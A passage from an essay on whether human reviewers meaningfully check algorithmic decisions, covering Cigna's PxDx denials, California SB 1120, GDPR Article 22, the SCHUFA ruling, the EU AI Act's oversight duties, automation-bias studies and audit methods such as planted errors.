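The California case is moving slowly. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed finishing their arguments over class-action status in March 2027, and the trial date was 30 November 2027. The court had not by then ruled on what the doctors did. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

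Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that some insurers sued by patients have denied that an algorithm handled the claims, and that proving otherwise can be difficult. Cigna (2025) disputes even the word, denying in its answer to the lawsuit that PxDx is an "algorithm".

### California's SB 1120

That denial would not help an insurer under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which took effect in January 2025 and covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". The law applies when health plans and insurers review whether care is medically necessary. California already allowed only a competent clinician to deny care on those grounds. SB 1120 adds that software may not "deny, delay, or modify" it, and describes what the clinician must do instead. The clinician must review and consider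 three things:

- the recommendation of the patient's own doctor
- the patient's medical history, where it is relevant
- the patient's individual circumstances

Software may still sort requests, summarise records and make recommendations. The ban doesn't mention approvals, and an older part of the law lets a plan's ordinary staff approve a request. But another sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, so it is not completely clear that software may approve a request alone. Any tool must use the patient's own clinical information and may not rely solely on data about a group. The plan must also periodically check the tool's performance and describe in its written policies how it uses and oversees the tool.

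State regulators can inspect the software. The Department of Managed Health Care, which oversees most California health plans, must also examine compliance during its regular on-site surveys and discuss it in its reports. It can fine a plan for each failure, and a wilful violation is a crime. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) gives the insurers that department supervises similar instructions and adds detail, mostly about discrimination.

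SB 1120 describes a proper review well, but an inspector would have trouble confirming that one took place, because the law sets no minimum time per case and does not require plans to record which parts of a file the clinician opened. The existing rules on denial notices may be more useful. When a plan refuses a request, it must give the patient's doctor the clinical reasons and the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the doctor can call and ask what that person considered.

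### Fines and other states

California fined Cigna $500,000 in September 2025 for denying claims as "not medically necessary" without a physician exercising clinical judgment, according to Becker's *12 payers recently fined by states*. Becker's doesn't link the fine to PxDx or SB 1120, and the state could have relied on the older rule. The fine shows that a regulator can detect and punish nominal review, but it was only about a fifth of what Cigna had expected to save each year by adding one nerve test to its list.

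Other states have passed similar laws with different wording. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly", and its insurance commissioner may audit their use at any time. Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, is close to California's. Nebraska's law, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits using AI as the sole basis for a denial. Arizona's, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

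The Nebraska wording is the easiest to evade. If a doctor clicks "agree", the insurer can argue that the software was not the only basis for the decision. Arizona's wording is stronger because it describes what the doctor has to do, although the state would still need evidence that the doctor did it.

### When a credit score is the decision

The European Union has dealt with the same problem in lending. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

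Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement took a decision outside the article, a bank would have an incentive to add an employee who approves every recommendation, and the applicant would lose the right to ask for a person to reconsider the case. European data protection authorities closed this gap in guidelines they adopted in 2018, where they say that a token gesture does not count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

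The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave applicants without an explanation, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

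This is a sensible way to treat a nominal reviewer, because it focuses on what determined the outcome rather than who announced it. The court did not say how strong the influence must be. The German court that referred the case had noted that a poor score leads to refusal in almost all consumer loan cases. But that pattern alone does little to show that the score determined the decisions, because a careful loan officer would also reject most applicants who are unlikely to repay.

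Applicants close to a bank's cut-off score provide better evidence. Suppose the cut-off is 600, and the bank approves 10 of the 200 applicants who score from 595 to 599 (5%) and 170 of the 200 who score from 600 to 604 (85%). The two groups have almost the same predicted risk, so loan officers who weighed each case for themselves would approve similar shares of both. The sudden jump shows that the score determines the decisions. The comparison needs only the scores and outcomes, which a bank normally has, but it can't show whether an officer considered any particular applicant. A bank could also hide the jump by approving a few more people just below the cut-off.

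American credit law relies less on human involvement. It requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, whether a person or a program made it.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems should involve. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A system like PxDx, which screens claims, may fall outside that wording.

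Companies that build high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's capabilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which means undue deference to a machine's advice
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Under Article 26, a bank or insurer that uses such a system must assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

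These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, when Article 50's marking rules took effect, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit and insurance systems.

Article 14 regulates whether a person can intervene. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require a company to measure the share they do catch. The duty on automation bias is particularly weak, since people who know about a bias can still be affected by it.

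### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required their involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. He proposed that an agency should first have to show that its form of oversight works, then get public approval for the system.

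Experiments since then mostly support his first point. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
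| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. AI training may not fix this. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of it. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice in every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points across all six cases, so it was probably about twice that in the three cases with bad advice.

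Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. They gave participants the same prediction and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. A Cigna doctor might therefore defer just as much to a nurse's recommendation, so replacing the software with a person might not improve the doctor's review.

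In one respect, these experiments probably overstate how well real reviewers catch errors. About a quarter of the mammogram suggestions were wrong, as was half of the advice given to the second group of Pakistani doctors, so attentive participants could learn to be suspicious. A reviewer whose software errs once in 200 cases could check 199 of them and find nothing. On the other hand, the participants knew that no patient would suffer if they were careless.

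### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, argues that the person closest to an automated system, such as a reviewer in this position, can take the blame for its failures despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

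One of her examples is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. People are bad at paying attention for hours when nothing happens, but Uber had designed a job that required it. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver was partly at fault, having reportedly been streaming a television show, but only Uber could have changed the software or put a second person in the car.

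The doctors at Cigna had a similar role. Their names were on the letters, but the company wrote the list, built the screen that allowed batch approval and, according to ProPublica, sent them monthly scorecards on how many cases they had handled. Individual doctors could have opened the files, but spending five minutes on each of 60,000 cases in a month would have taken one doctor 5,000 hours. A rule that punishes only the person who signs would not change that workload. Liability should extend to whoever sets the number of cases and decides what the reviewer can see.

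Some people would go further and remove the human reviewer. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve performance when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. As models improve, a reviewer who overrules them on routine cases will more often add an error than remove one.

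Reviewers are still worth keeping, partly because they can obtain information that the software lacks, for example by ringing the patient's doctor. They can also object, and much of what the public knows about PxDx came from former Cigna doctors and executives who talked to reporters. Real review also costs money, which discourages an insurer from denying thousands of small claims just to see who appeals. These benefits depend on reviewers having time and authority, so they don't justify keeping a reviewer who only signs. It makes sense to let software approve the easy cases and spend reviewers' time on refusals and unusual ones.

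### Testing whether review is real

An insurer's records often contain the time spent on each case. A very short time can rule out a real review, because nobody can read a ten-page file in two seconds. A longer time is weak evidence that a review happened, because a doctor can leave a file open while answering email, and an employer can add a timer that blocks the "approve" button for a minute. Averages can also make honest work look bad. A doctor who spent 20 minutes confirming that a policy never covers a certain test, then signed 1,000 identical denials, would average 1.2 seconds a case. Inspectors need the time for each case and a log of which documents the doctor opened.

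The share of recommendations that reviewers overturn is easy to calculate but also easy to misread. This example compares two insurers whose software each recommends 10,000 denials, and it assumes that doctors never overturn a correct denial.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 1,000 | 130 |
| Wrong recommendations overturned | 120 | 120 |
| Share of all recommendations overturned | 1.2% | 1.2% |
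| Share of errors caught | 12% | 92% |
| Wrong denials that reach patients | 880 | 10 |

An inspector who saw only the overturn rate could not tell these insurers apart. If the regulator demanded a higher rate, reviewers could meet it by reversing decisions on some cheap claims at random. Counting successful appeals is no substitute, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, nobody would look again at 285,000 of 300,000 denials.

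An auditor can directly measure how often doctors catch the software's errors by planting some. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Suppose an auditor slips 100 wrong recommendations into the doctors' normal work and they catch 12. Allowing for chance, the true catch rate is probably between 7% and 20%. At a rate of 12%, if the software recommends 10,000 denials a month and 5% are wrong, the doctors would catch about 60 of the 500 errors and send out the other 440.

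The auditor also needs to know how often the doctors overturn correct recommendations. If they also reject 12 of 100 correct ones, they are no better than someone rejecting 12% of cases at random. If they reject only one, they can recognise some errors, and the auditor should check the timings to find out why they miss so many. If the doctors spent four minutes on each of the 12 errors they caught and two seconds on each of the 88 they missed, they probably judge well when they read a file but don't have time to read most of them. If they spent a minute on each of the 100, the problem is more likely to be deference to the software or a screen that hides important facts.

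An insurer can rig this test by planting absurd errors, such as a refusal to cover a broken leg because the patient is too young. Doctors may also recognise planted cases and warn each other. Someone outside the company should therefore choose the cases, ideally from real denials that independent reviewers later overturned. Van Terheyden's claim would be a good choice. The auditor must intercept every planted denial before it reaches a patient. Small samples are unreliable for judging individual doctors. A doctor who catches one of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

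A company can also have doctors record their own judgment before they see the software's recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found in an experiment with 199 people that designs like this reduced overreliance on AI, although participants liked them less. With PxDx, the company would also have to mix in claims that the software had approved. Only mismatches reach the doctors, so they would know the software's recommendation even if the company hid it.

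Having doctors record a decision on every claim before seeing the software's advice would be expensive, but an auditor could learn a lot from a random sample. If doctors working blind approved 20% of the claims that the software wanted to deny (40 of 200), while doctors who saw its advice approved 1.2% of such claims, the software would clearly be influencing the second group. The comparison would not show which group was right. Doctors could defeat the test by entering a placeholder decision first or by privately asking a chatbot, so at least some of these reviews should take place in a supervised room.

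Written reasons let other people check the judgment. The second letter to van Terheyden at least gave a reason he could challenge, since demanding proof of an earlier deficiency obviously made no sense. But a language model can write a fluent reason for any decision in seconds, and the doctor can sign it unread. Identical wording across decisions doesn't prove that the review was nominal, because identical cases deserve the same reason. Auditors should look for a relevant fact in the patient's file that is missing from the software's recommendation, then phone the doctor and ask what difference it made.
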